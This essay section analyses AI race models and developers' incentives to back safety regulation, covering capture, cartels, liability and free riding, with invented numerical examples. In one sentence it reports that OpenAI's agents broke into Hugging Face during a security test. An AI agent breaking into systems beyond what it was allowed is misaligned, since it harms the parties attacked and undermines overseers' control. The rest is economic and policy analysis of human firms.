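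In their model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

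Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the risk of disaster also rises by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = μ/(*en*). With four teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, each team therefore chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

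The formulas for all three states of knowledge give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams, enmity and μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 4 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the greatest risks, so disaster is likely mainly when every team happens to be weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. Making capabilities public is usually more dangerous than having each team know only its own, but it can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, as in the last row.

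The model also implies, though Armstrong and colleagues do not say so, that selfish teams could accept a binding safety rule even if they all knew who was ahead. Suppose that all capabilities are public, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the next team. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so it has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A binding rule that required full safety from everyone would lower every score but leave the order unchanged. The leader would still win, its AI would be safe, and the other teams would be no worse off. In the four-developer example, a firm that expects to lead refuses the rule because it would have to share the prize. A leader may be much more willing to accept a rule that slows all firms equally.

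Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, challenge the finding about public information. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this in a model of two states, where a number, *m*, sets how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, but more than 99 per cent if *m* is 50. They find that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it is safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close.

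They also give a historical example of the harm that ignorance can do. The American government put speed before safety partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

The effect of adding competitors depends on the model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams usually increase the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that all players die if their activity passes some unknown threshold, and finds that extra players make the race less reckless. In his model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. If that is right, an agreement that doesn't include the most reckless developer may achieve little.

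Equality between rivals also has mixed effects. In the four-developer example, equal firms accept the rule because each has only a 25 per cent chance of leading. But Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. In their model, each state chooses separately whether to pause, and nobody punishes a state that races. So firms that are level may readily agree to a binding rule but be unable to trust each other to pause without one. Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause attractive in more situations.

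The likely winner becomes clearer as a race goes on, which suggests that firms should try to agree early. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people choose between safe and unsafe development in a game of several rounds, and found that players took more risks when they fell behind. A late agreement may therefore have to satisfy a leader that wants to keep its lead and followers that have already begun to take more risks.

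### What if firms disagree about the danger?

In *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, Vanberg and Buchanan (1989) divide a person's preference for a rule into her interest, meaning what she wants to happen, and her theory of what the rule would do. They suggest that the idea of a social contract mainly concerns interests, while the idea of agreement through dialogue mainly concerns theories.

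Two AI developers can have the same interests and still disagree about a rule. Suppose both rate their chance of leading at 35 per cent. One believes that a race without the rule has a 30 per cent chance of destroying all payoffs, so it expects a payoff of 8.3 from racing and accepts the rule. The other puts that danger at 5 per cent, so it expects 11.2 from racing and refuses. At this chance of leading, a firm accepts the rule only if it puts the danger above about 15 per cent.

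The worried firm could pay the sceptical one 1.5 to accept the rule, and both would expect to gain. But then any firm could earn money by claiming to think that AI is safe. Settling the disagreement through discussion would be better, if that worked. Buchanan and Tullock were optimistic that it would, because they thought that disagreements behind the veil would mostly be about how rules work, and that analysis and reasonable discussion could resolve them.

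Their optimism is reasonable for accident law, because people can learn from many past accidents. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so developers have much less evidence to discuss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, with several of the programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

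A firm's interests can also influence its theories about the danger. A firm that profits from racing has a reason to believe reassuring evidence, and its managers may believe it sincerely. So when a firm refuses a rule, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it disagrees about the danger or just expects to win. The two explanations differ in that a serious accident could change every firm's estimate of the danger at once, even if it didn't change their chances of leading.

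### People who never agreed

The four-developer example includes only the developers' payoffs. Customers and everyone else exposed to the risk have no vote on the rule, although they may have more at stake than the companies. An executive choosing behind Rawls's veil would take them into account, because she would not know whether she worked for a developer. Buchanan's veil helps them only if they are among the people who must agree.

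Brennan and Buchanan recognise this condition. They write that imposing an agreement's terms on people who did not make it would "negate the legitimacy of the whole construction". *Viktor Vanberg's comment* (2013) explains that consent is easier to establish in a private club, because people show that they accept its constitution by founding or joining it. A developer consents in the same way when it signs a safety pact, but the people exposed to risk from its models have not joined anything. Their silence does not amount to consent either. *Constitutional catallaxy*, which questions Buchanan's account of agreement, points out that people can acquiesce in a system of government without truly accepting it.

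An agreement among developers could even be a cartel, in which competitors agree to restrict what they sell or to raise prices. The rule in the example raises the developers' combined payoff by 4. Suppose it also leaves customers worse off by 15, because new models arrive later and cost more. If the rule prevents an expected harm to the public of 50, everyone other than the developers is better off by 35 overall, but if the harm it prevents is 5, they are worse off by 10. The developers would sign in both cases, so their agreement is no evidence that the rule is good for anyone else.

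The firms might also reject a rule that the public badly needs. Suppose a stricter rule would give each of the four firms only 8 but spare the public a harm of 100. If each firm rates its chance of leading at 25 per cent, it expects 9 from racing, so all four refuse. Under Buchanan and Tullock's approach, the public could pay each firm slightly more than 1 to accept.

Many people would object to paying a company not to endanger them. Brennan and Buchanan discuss a similar problem with land reform. Everyone could gain if the new owners compensated the old ones, but the reform may fail because people who consider the old estates unjust refuse to pay for them. Compensating the old owners implies that they are entitled to what they would give up. With AI, people disagree about whether a developer is entitled to impose the risk.

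A legislature can impose the stricter rule without paying the developers. Its voters include many of the people at risk, but not people in other countries or future generations, who could also suffer if something went badly wrong.

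## When does a firm profit from being regulated?

A legislature can impose a safety rule without the developers' consent, but it usually hears from them while writing it, and some of them may ask for the rule. Economists have described several ways a selfish firm can gain from regulation, even if it doesn't believe in the danger. Each would lead to a different kind of rule.

### Costs that hurt rivals more

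In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure hurts its competitors more. Rivals with higher costs charge more or sell less, so the firm can raise its own price or take over their customers. It profits if it gains more from this than the measure costs it.

A firm is more likely to profit from a rule that imposes fixed costs, which are the same for every firm whatever its size. For example, a rule might require each AI developer to spend $50 million a year on audits.

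| Developer's annual revenue | Share of revenue spent on audits |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | 1% |
| $500 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 50% |

The largest developer can easily afford the audits, but the smallest probably can't survive the cost. The largest still profits from the rule only if it wins enough business to recover the $50 million it spends on audits. Suppose 20 developers with sales of $100 million each close down, and the largest wins a quarter of their combined $2 billion in sales. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, it earns an extra $100 million, twice what the audits cost. If only five such developers close, it earns an extra $25 million and loses money on the rule.

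If audits instead cost every firm 0.1 per cent of its revenue, a developer with $100 million in revenue pays $100,000 and stays in business. So a firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs will ask for duties that have a high fixed cost and apply to small firms too. It also has less reason to worry about free riders than the sponsor of a neutral rule, because it keeps much of the benefit.

### Capture, and allies with better motives

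George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes and fix prices, which firms find hard to do by themselves. The public rarely resists, because each person loses so little. If a rule brings one company $500 million a year and costs each of 250 million people $2, the company will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone else will object. Stigler's theory predicts licences that are hard for new firms to get.

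The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers AI especially vulnerable to regulatory capture because officials depend on developers' technical knowledge. A developer can use this dependence to suggest legal definitions that shift the burden onto other firms.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such a rule can win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same laws because their legal competitors would have to close for a day. The laws restricted selling rather than drinking, which suited the bootleggers. Yandle's theory predicts rules like this, with campaigners supplying a respectable purpose and firms profiting from the details.

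The R Street Institute casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere and that people in an industry may share their worries, so one company could play both parts. The theory is little help in judging whether a rule is needed. A developer's profit from a safety rule would not show that the danger is exaggerated, just as the bootleggers' profits were no evidence that Sunday drinking was harmless.

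### A mild rule in place of a harsh one

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, examines firms that restrain themselves to avoid regulation. Citizens have to spend time and money to campaign for a new law, and if firms clean up enough on their own, the campaign is no longer worth the trouble. The paper reports that American firms cut their toxic emissions more where conservation groups were gaining members.

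The threat of regulation explains voluntary restraint better than it explains support for a binding rule. But campaigners may not trust a promise that firms can withdraw, so firms may have to back a mild law instead. Suppose a harsh law would cost a firm 100 and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. The firm expects to lose 40, so it gains by backing a mild law that costs 15 and ends the campaign. If the harsh law has only a 10 per cent chance, the firm expects to lose 10 and does better to oppose both. The theory therefore predicts that firms will stop supporting regulation when the threat fades, and that they will want the mild law to block stricter ones, for example by overriding state laws.

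Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, give the example of facial recognition. In 2019, as calls grew to ban police from using it, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington state eventually passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and consultation instead of a ban. Brennan, Kak and Myers West feared that Congress would do something similar with AI by requiring companies to disclose basic information and then stopping states from requiring more.

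Amodei's November proposal only partly fits this pattern. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, he wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed in most areas, whereas a firm trying to forestall harsher rules would want federal law to stop states from going further. But he also rejects a full pause, while Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A milder federal law might weaken support for their ban, whether or not Amodei intends it to.

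### Customers, insurers and lawsuits

A bank that buys an AI model can't easily check how carefully the developer tested it, so a careful developer gains from an outside inspection that customers trust.

Insurers have the same difficulty telling careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a careful developer causes claims of $10 million a year on average and a careless one $50 million. If an insurer cannot tell them apart and expects equal numbers of each, it has to charge each developer at least $30 million a year. An audit that identified the careful developer could save that developer $20 million a year, so it would willingly pay for one. The careless developer would oppose the audit because its premium would rise by the same amount.

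This predicts that careful firms will support inspections with published results, though they need only a certificate or an insurance contract, not a law that binds their rivals. They have more reason to want such a law if one company's accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry. The same fear motivated chemical and nuclear companies.

Sacks thinks commercial pressure already does much to make AI companies safer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports that he afterwards called it "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some power for reliability, and wrote that both face enormous product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. His argument is sound for harm to customers, and for any harm that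 a court can trace to a company able to pay for it. It is weaker for a disaster whose damages exceed the company's assets, and customers may be content with a model that is dangerous only to other people.

A firm might also accept regulation in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort liability (claims for damages) when customers misuse their models. Several bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and the government would oversee them to stop them from competing by being lax.

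Suppose certification costs $50 million a year, and a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $10 billion in damages for misuse. It expects to lose $100 million a year, so it gains by joining the certification scheme. A small developer with assets of $500 million can't lose more than that, so at the same risk it expects to lose only $5 million a year and stays out. The scheme would attract the firms that can afford to pay damages, and could miss small firms whose models are just as dangerous.

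The people harmed may also lose. If certification halves the chance of misuse, the expected harm falls from $100 million to $50 million. But the victims must now bear that $50 million themselves, whereas previously a developer able to pay $10 billion would have compensated them in full. They would need another source of compensation, such as a public fund.

Another advantage for developers, according to Ball, is that a certifying body could pass safety information between them. Companies that share this information directly may break antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

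Sacks has accused the developers of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability." But in another passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote in November that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". This is strong evidence that Amodei did not make his proposal to gain protection from lawsuits.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

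In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study two firms that earn more when their product is safer. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both firms. The firms then bargain over how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer but not less safe. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

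In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally, a firm that adds *x* gains *x*/2 in revenue at a cost of *x*². Without regulation, each firm does best to add 0.25, which brings safety to 0.5. The table compares this outcome with three sets of floors, keeping the equal split.

| Floor | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
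|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 for the specialist only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If a safety floor of 0.49 applies only to the specialist, the generalist contributes nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would be without the rule. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist earns more by contributing as before.

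Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over the revenue split once they know the floor. With a floor of 0.49, the generalist then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and provides half the safety, while the specialist makes no profit. Safety still falls to 0.49. They prove that whenever both firms get some of the revenue, some floor just below the unregulated level makes the product less safe.

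Safety floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist double the final level of safety and raise both payoffs by a third. The firms could not achieve this with promises, because once the generalist had brought the model to 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.313 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by continuing to 1. Stopping at 0.75 would leave the generalist with 0.125, so the generalist would not invest enough to reach 0.5 in the first place. Both firms therefore have reason to want a law that holds them to the higher levels, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some real companies call for regulation.

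Floors can also be too high to benefit both firms. If the specialist's floor is always twice the generalist's, both firms gain only when the specialist's floor is between 0.5 and 1.5. A selfish generalist would rather have a floor of 0.6 that binds only the specialist, which gives the generalist a payoff of 0.297 instead of 0.25. If the model is right, developers of general-purpose AI will be tempted to lobby for rules on the companies that use their models.

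It applies less well to Anthropic and OpenAI because they compete for customers, while the generalist and the specialist share the revenue from one product. It also assumes that customers pay more for every improvement in safety, and it leaves out harm to anyone other than customers.

### The charge against AI developers

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he attacked the proposed AI counterpart to FINRA, saying that it was described as self-regulation but would be a new government agency that approved models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

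On 13 September, the day after the first appeals by Amodei and Altman, he told both men to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they needed nobody's permission and should stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. But antitrust law may forbid two leading competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Each company could slow down alone without legal risk, but it would then be a careful firm competing with a rival that rushes.

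Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the cartel charge on the same day in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* His main example is credit ratings. In 1975 the American securities regulator officially recognised three rating firms, but it never published criteria for others to qualify. The three firms also took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the risky mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The comparison is a good warning about evaluators whom developers choose and pay, but it applies less to a system open to any evaluator that meets published criteria.

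Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, so he has a commercial interest too. He agrees that AI needs guardrails. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports his view that the public and government should find the solutions, in consultation with industry.

Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Amodei had asked in September for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Such a waiver would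 be little help to a cartel if it were limited to test results and security threats, but could be a great help if it covered release dates.

The critics disagree about how strong the leading companies are. Sacks describes a duopoly, and notes that the companies say their lead is growing. Von Thun says that they "don't have huge moats", meaning lasting protection from competitors. The R Street Institute reports that the lead has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. The leaders have a stronger motive to keep others out if they are vulnerable than if they are far ahead, though even then they might profit from competing less with each other. So evidence for a duopoly supports the charge that the leaders are acting as a cartel better than the charge that they want to shut out small firms.

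Amodei has denied that he wants to burden smaller companies. In a passage that the conservative site HotAir quotes, he says the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". The technology newsletter Newcomer defended the company in *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, citing Anthropic's long record of concern about safety. The article adds that this concern has been good for business because it helps Anthropic recruit and keep the best researchers. That makes the company's motives harder to judge from outside, since a sincere firm and a selfish one would both want those researchers.

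### Who is exempt, what it costs and who can be blocked

The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of a firm's motives than what the rule's supporters or critics say. A firm trying to hurt small competitors would want the rule to cover them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic published a framework for regulating AI developers in June 2026. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer earning $100 million would normally be exempt.

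HotAir objects that sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress also sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, about 1 per cent of what today's frontier models use. This low threshold does little harm to small firms if the draft includes the test of revenue or spending, but the critics have a much stronger case if it doesn't.

Even with the exemption, a growing competitor could suffer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If the law required every covered developer to spend $200 million a year on evaluation, a developer that had just passed $500 million in revenue would spend about 40 per cent of it this way. Anthropic may be paying for more than a law would require.

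A duty can also be harder for one kind of developer to meet, whatever its size. Ball notes that companies that publish their models' weights often can't monitor how people use them, and can't stop users from removing the safeguards. A law that required either would favour Anthropic and OpenAI over developers of open models. But open models may be dangerous, so someone who cared only about safety could also write such a law.

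Audits and regular risk reports are largely fixed costs, which fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. Amodei's proposed waiting period is different, because it would most hold back the firm that is ahead and would otherwise move fastest. Some critics still consider the proposal selfish. One critic quoted by HotAir thinks Anthropic had fallen behind schedule and wanted its competitors to wait. That motive would make sense only if Anthropic were behind, and most of its critics say it is ahead.

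The government's power to block models is the hardest part of Amodei's proposal to explain as capture, because Anthropic's own models would be among the first examined. A selfish firm might accept this if it expected friendly evaluators. Sacks says METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative adds that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The proposal allows evaluators to come directly from the government, which would answer most of this objection if the government also chose and paid them.

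Amodei proposed giving the government this power just five months after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to cut off access to its latest models. That suggests more than a wish to burden competitors. But he also wanted the government to follow a defined administrative process when using the power, and a firm that had just faced a sudden order might prefer a predictable law for entirely selfish reasons.

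## Who bears the cost of getting a rule adopted?

A firm that expects a rule to hurt its rivals has a reason to pay for lobbyists. A neutral rule, which binds every developer alike and favours none, has no such obvious sponsor. Somebody still has to draft it, collect evidence for it, persuade legislators and put up with its opponents' anger.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are five developers and this work costs 3. The rule brings each developer 1, because they can all stop cutting corners together, and it brings outsiders 100 by making accidents rarer. A selfish firm that did the work alone would spend 3 to gain 1. If all five firms leave the work to somebody else, the developers and outsiders together miss out on a rule worth 105.

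In the last chapter of *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan ask whether "constitutional revolution" is possible in a democracy. They want to know how ordinary people could improve their rules by agreement, so they exclude juntas and other groups that seize power and impose their own rules. Uncertainty about the future and compensation for losers can remove much of the conflict over a new rule, but Brennan and Buchanan suspect that free riding is harder to overcome.

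They ask what the constitutional equivalent of patent law would be. An inventor can get a temporary monopoly on a new machine, and an entrepreneur who finds a better way to organise production keeps the profit, but someone who designs a better rule cannot charge the millions of people who benefit from it. The self-interest postulate explains much of how parties, lobbies and government agencies behave, but not why anyone would spend time and money on a general improvement in the rules. They ask, "Why should anyone do 'good'?" and admit that economists who stay within their discipline have no satisfying reply.

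If nobody does this work, rules will change only when some group imposes new ones for its own benefit, or through slow, unplanned evolution that may or may not improve them. Brennan and Buchanan reject both. They conclude that anyone who hopes for reform must introduce "elements that violate the self-interest postulate". This is a large concession, because their book's preface recommends rules as a way out of social conflict that doesn't require people to become morally better.

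### Why public spirit costs less in choosing rules

Brennan and Buchanan assume only that people value the good of the whole community to some degree, beyond their own share of it, while still caring about their private interests. They ask why people who care about the public good would have bad rules, or need rules at all. Their answer is that acting on this concern requires a sacrifice, which is usually much smaller when people choose rules than when they act under them.

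Charity is an example. A person might agree to a $100 tax to help the poor if everyone in a similar position also had to pay it, but give $50 or less without the tax. This need not be hypocritical. If a million people pay the tax, her agreement to give up $100 is part of a bargain that raises $100 million, whereas a private gift of $100 raises only $100.

A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and outsiders gain little because the rivals keep racing. A rule slows the rivals too. Suppose slowing down alone would cost a firm 40 and spare outsiders a harm of 20. The table shows how much weight a firm must give outsiders' gains, relative to its own, before each action is worth taking.

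| Action | Net cost to the firm | Gain to outsiders | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the rule | 2 | 100 | Above 2% |
| Slowing down alone | 40 | 20 | Above 200% |

A firm that secures the rule gives up 3 and gains 1, so it needs to value outsiders' gain of 100 at more than 2, which means giving outsiders' interests more than 2 per cent of the weight it gives its own. To slow down alone, it would have to give their interests more than twice the weight of its own. Hardly any company does, and shareholders would probably replace the managers of one that did. A firm that lobbies for a rule while it races may therefore be sincere, since any weight between 2 and 200 per cent would lead it to do both.

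Brennan and Buchanan say that a shared moral norm has much less "work to do" when people choose rules. In the two-firm game, conscience has to overcome a direct gain from rushing. But a firm that ignores a campaign for a neutral rule mostly saves itself trouble, so a mild concern for others may be enough to overcome its indifference.

This depends on the rule being neutral in its effects as well as its wording. If a leading developer expected the rule to cost it 10, it would need a weight above 10 per cent to agree, before spending anything on the campaign. The philosopher Loren Lomasky, writing in Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan as Political Philosopher* (2013), doubted that people are often uncertain enough about how a rule will affect them. In his example of public pensions, everyone knows which generation they belong to, so they can see fairly well how a limit on borrowing from future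 taxpayers would affect them. He did not share Buchanan's optimism about reform, though he could not think of a more promising strategy.

People must also agree on what is good. Brennan and Buchanan warn that if their ideas of it differ widely, attempts to do good will look like random departures from selfishness. Suppose one developer thinks the rule would benefit outsiders by 100, while another thinks it would harm them by 100 by delaying new medicines. Each would gain 1 from the rule as a company, and each gives outsiders' gains and losses a weight of 3 per cent. The first values the rule at 4 and will pay 3 to secure it. The second counts the harm to outsiders as 3, so it would pay up to 2 to stop the rule. The two firms therefore spend money opposing each other even though both are public-spirited.

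### Agreeing is cheaper than proposing

The charity example explains why someone would agree to a rule better than it explains why someone would propose one. The taxpayer pays her $100 only if the tax passes, so a low chance of passage reduces her expected cost in proportion to the expected benefit. But a firm that drafts a bill and campaigns for it pays for that work whether or not the bill passes.

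Let *q* be the amount by which a firm's campaign raises the chance of adoption, and *w* the weight it gives to outsiders' gains. The firm will pay 3 only if *q*(1 + 100*w*) is greater than 3. This section has so far assumed that *q* is 1, which means that the campaign is certain to succeed and the rule has no chance without it.

| Increase in the chance of adoption | Weight needed to pay for the campaign |
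|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 2% |
| 50 points | 5% |
| 10 points | 29% |
| 1 point | 299% |

If the campaign makes a difference of less than about 1.5 percentage points, proposing the rule takes more public spirit than slowing down alone. An ordinary citizen would normally make far less difference than that, but the head of a frontier developer may make much more, because legislators listen to him and newspapers print what he writes. Brennan and Buchanan's argument therefore applies better to a prominent company proposing a rule than to the large electorates they had in mind. It also suggests why companies might support bills drafted by others but rarely draft their own.

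Mild public spirit does not end free riding, either. Suppose *q* is 1 again and all five firms give outsiders a weight of 3 per cent. Each values the rule at 4 and would pay 3 for it if nobody else did. But a firm that pays gains 1 on net, while a firm that waits gains 4 if another firm pays. Waiting is as good as paying when there is a one-in-four chance that at least one of the other four firms will pay. If the firms decide separately and are all equally likely to pay, that happens when each has about a 7 per cent chance of paying, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that nobody pays.

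If each firm gives outsiders' welfare a weight of 10 per cent, it values the rule at 11, and the chance that nobody pays falls to about 20 per cent. Stronger concern for outsiders lowers that chance, but so would a short conversation in which the firms agree who goes first.

### Can a handful of developers do without public spirit?

Brennan and Buchanan's despair about self-interest applies to large societies. They say it is "relatively easy" to imagine a small group of players in a continuing game changing their own rules, and ask what the equivalent would be for millions. The frontier developers are a small group, so their situation is closer to the easier case.

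*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains how a group's size affects whether its members will contribute to a common benefit. In a large group, each member gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so nobody contributes without a separate reward or compulsion. In a small group, one member may gain so much that it would bear the whole cost itself. Olson called this a privileged group. He also argued that the largest member tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost, while smaller members free-ride.

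In the example, the rule brings the five developers 5 in total. If one developer gets 3.5 and the others share the remaining 1.5, that developer can pay 3 to get the rule adopted and still come out 0.5 ahead, so it has reason to pay even if it doesn't care about outsiders. A company might gain this much more than its rivals, even from a rule that is fair to everyone, because it has more to lose from a public backlash after an accident.

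A small group of equal firms can also get a rule adopted without public spirit. Four out of five firms could share the cost, each paying 0.75 for a rule that brings it 1. If one of the four dropped out, the other three would have to pay 1 each, which would leave them no net gain, so the campaign would collapse. The firm that dropped out would lose its own gain of 0.25. Each of the four therefore has a selfish reason to stay, although all five would like to be the one left out. In an industry of 5,000 firms, almost any member could leave without anyone noticing.

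Buchanan worked through a small bargain of this kind in *Beyond Pragmatism*, the tenth chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). A rich man owns an asset that earns $100,000 a year, and the government takes half in tax. A poor man earns $5,000. The government's programmes are worth $10,000 to the rich man and $20,000 to the poor man, so $50,000 of taxes produces only $30,000 of benefits. The rich man offers a third of his asset in return for ending the taxes and the programmes.

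| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich man** | $60,000 | $66,667 |
| **Poor man** | $25,000 | $38,333 |

Both men gain, and their combined gain of $20,000 is the amount the government had been wasting. The rich man has good reason to make the offer himself. But if there were a thousand such pairs, and drafting and negotiating a new constitution cost $50,000, no single person would gain enough in a year to pay for it, although the total gain would be $20 million a year. (A patient investor might still pay if he could count on his own gain for many years.) Buchanan's example shows that a bargain acceptable to everyone can exist, but not that anyone in a large society would arrange it.

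Brennan and Buchanan's conclusion is too strong when there are only a few developers. A selfish firm or group of firms could fund a campaign for a neutral rule. A firm could also get a private reward for proposing one, such as good recruits or the trust of officials, much as a patent rewards an inventor. In the example, any private reward worth more than 2 makes the campaign profitable for a single firm.

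However, a selfish sponsor chooses the rule that benefits it most. Suppose the largest developer can promote either of two versions at the same cost. The neutral version brings it 1 and outsiders 100, while a version with weaker tests and heavier paperwork brings it 5 and outsiders 40. A developer that gives outsiders' benefits a weight of *w* relative to its own, but ignores the effect on its rivals, prefers the neutral version only if 1 + 100*w* is greater than 5 + 40*w*, which requires a weight above about 7 per cent. A weight of 3 per cent would have been enough to make it pay for the neutral version if that were the only one on offer.

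Having few developers also doesn't help when the rule leaves them worse off as a group. If it costs each developer 1 and brings outsiders 100, no arrangement among selfish firms will produce it. A firm that gives outsiders a weight above 4 per cent would still pay for it. The outsiders have the most to gain, but they are the kind of large group that Olson thought would fail to organise.

When only a handful of firms are involved, public spirit affects which rule they propose more than whether they propose one. A developer that pays for a campaign may be public-spirited, or it may be the largest member of a privileged group, with enough to gain from the rule to justify paying for the campaign alone. Its willingness to accept the less profitable of two workable drafts would be better evidence of public spirit.

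### Does this abandon the symmetry argument?

Brennan and Buchanan criticised other economists for assuming that people become less selfish when they move from business into government. Buchanan seems to have made the same mistake if he assumed that people are selfish as traders, voters and officials but public-spirited when they choose rules.

In Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan* (2013), an online discussion held after Buchanan's death, Brennan asked why selfish people would enforce or obey the rules they had agreed on. He thought Buchanan had "a blind spot" about this closely related problem. He suggested that if the answer requires a less selfish model of people, economists may have to use that model for markets and everyday politics too, to be consistent. The same reasoning applies to the people who propose rules.

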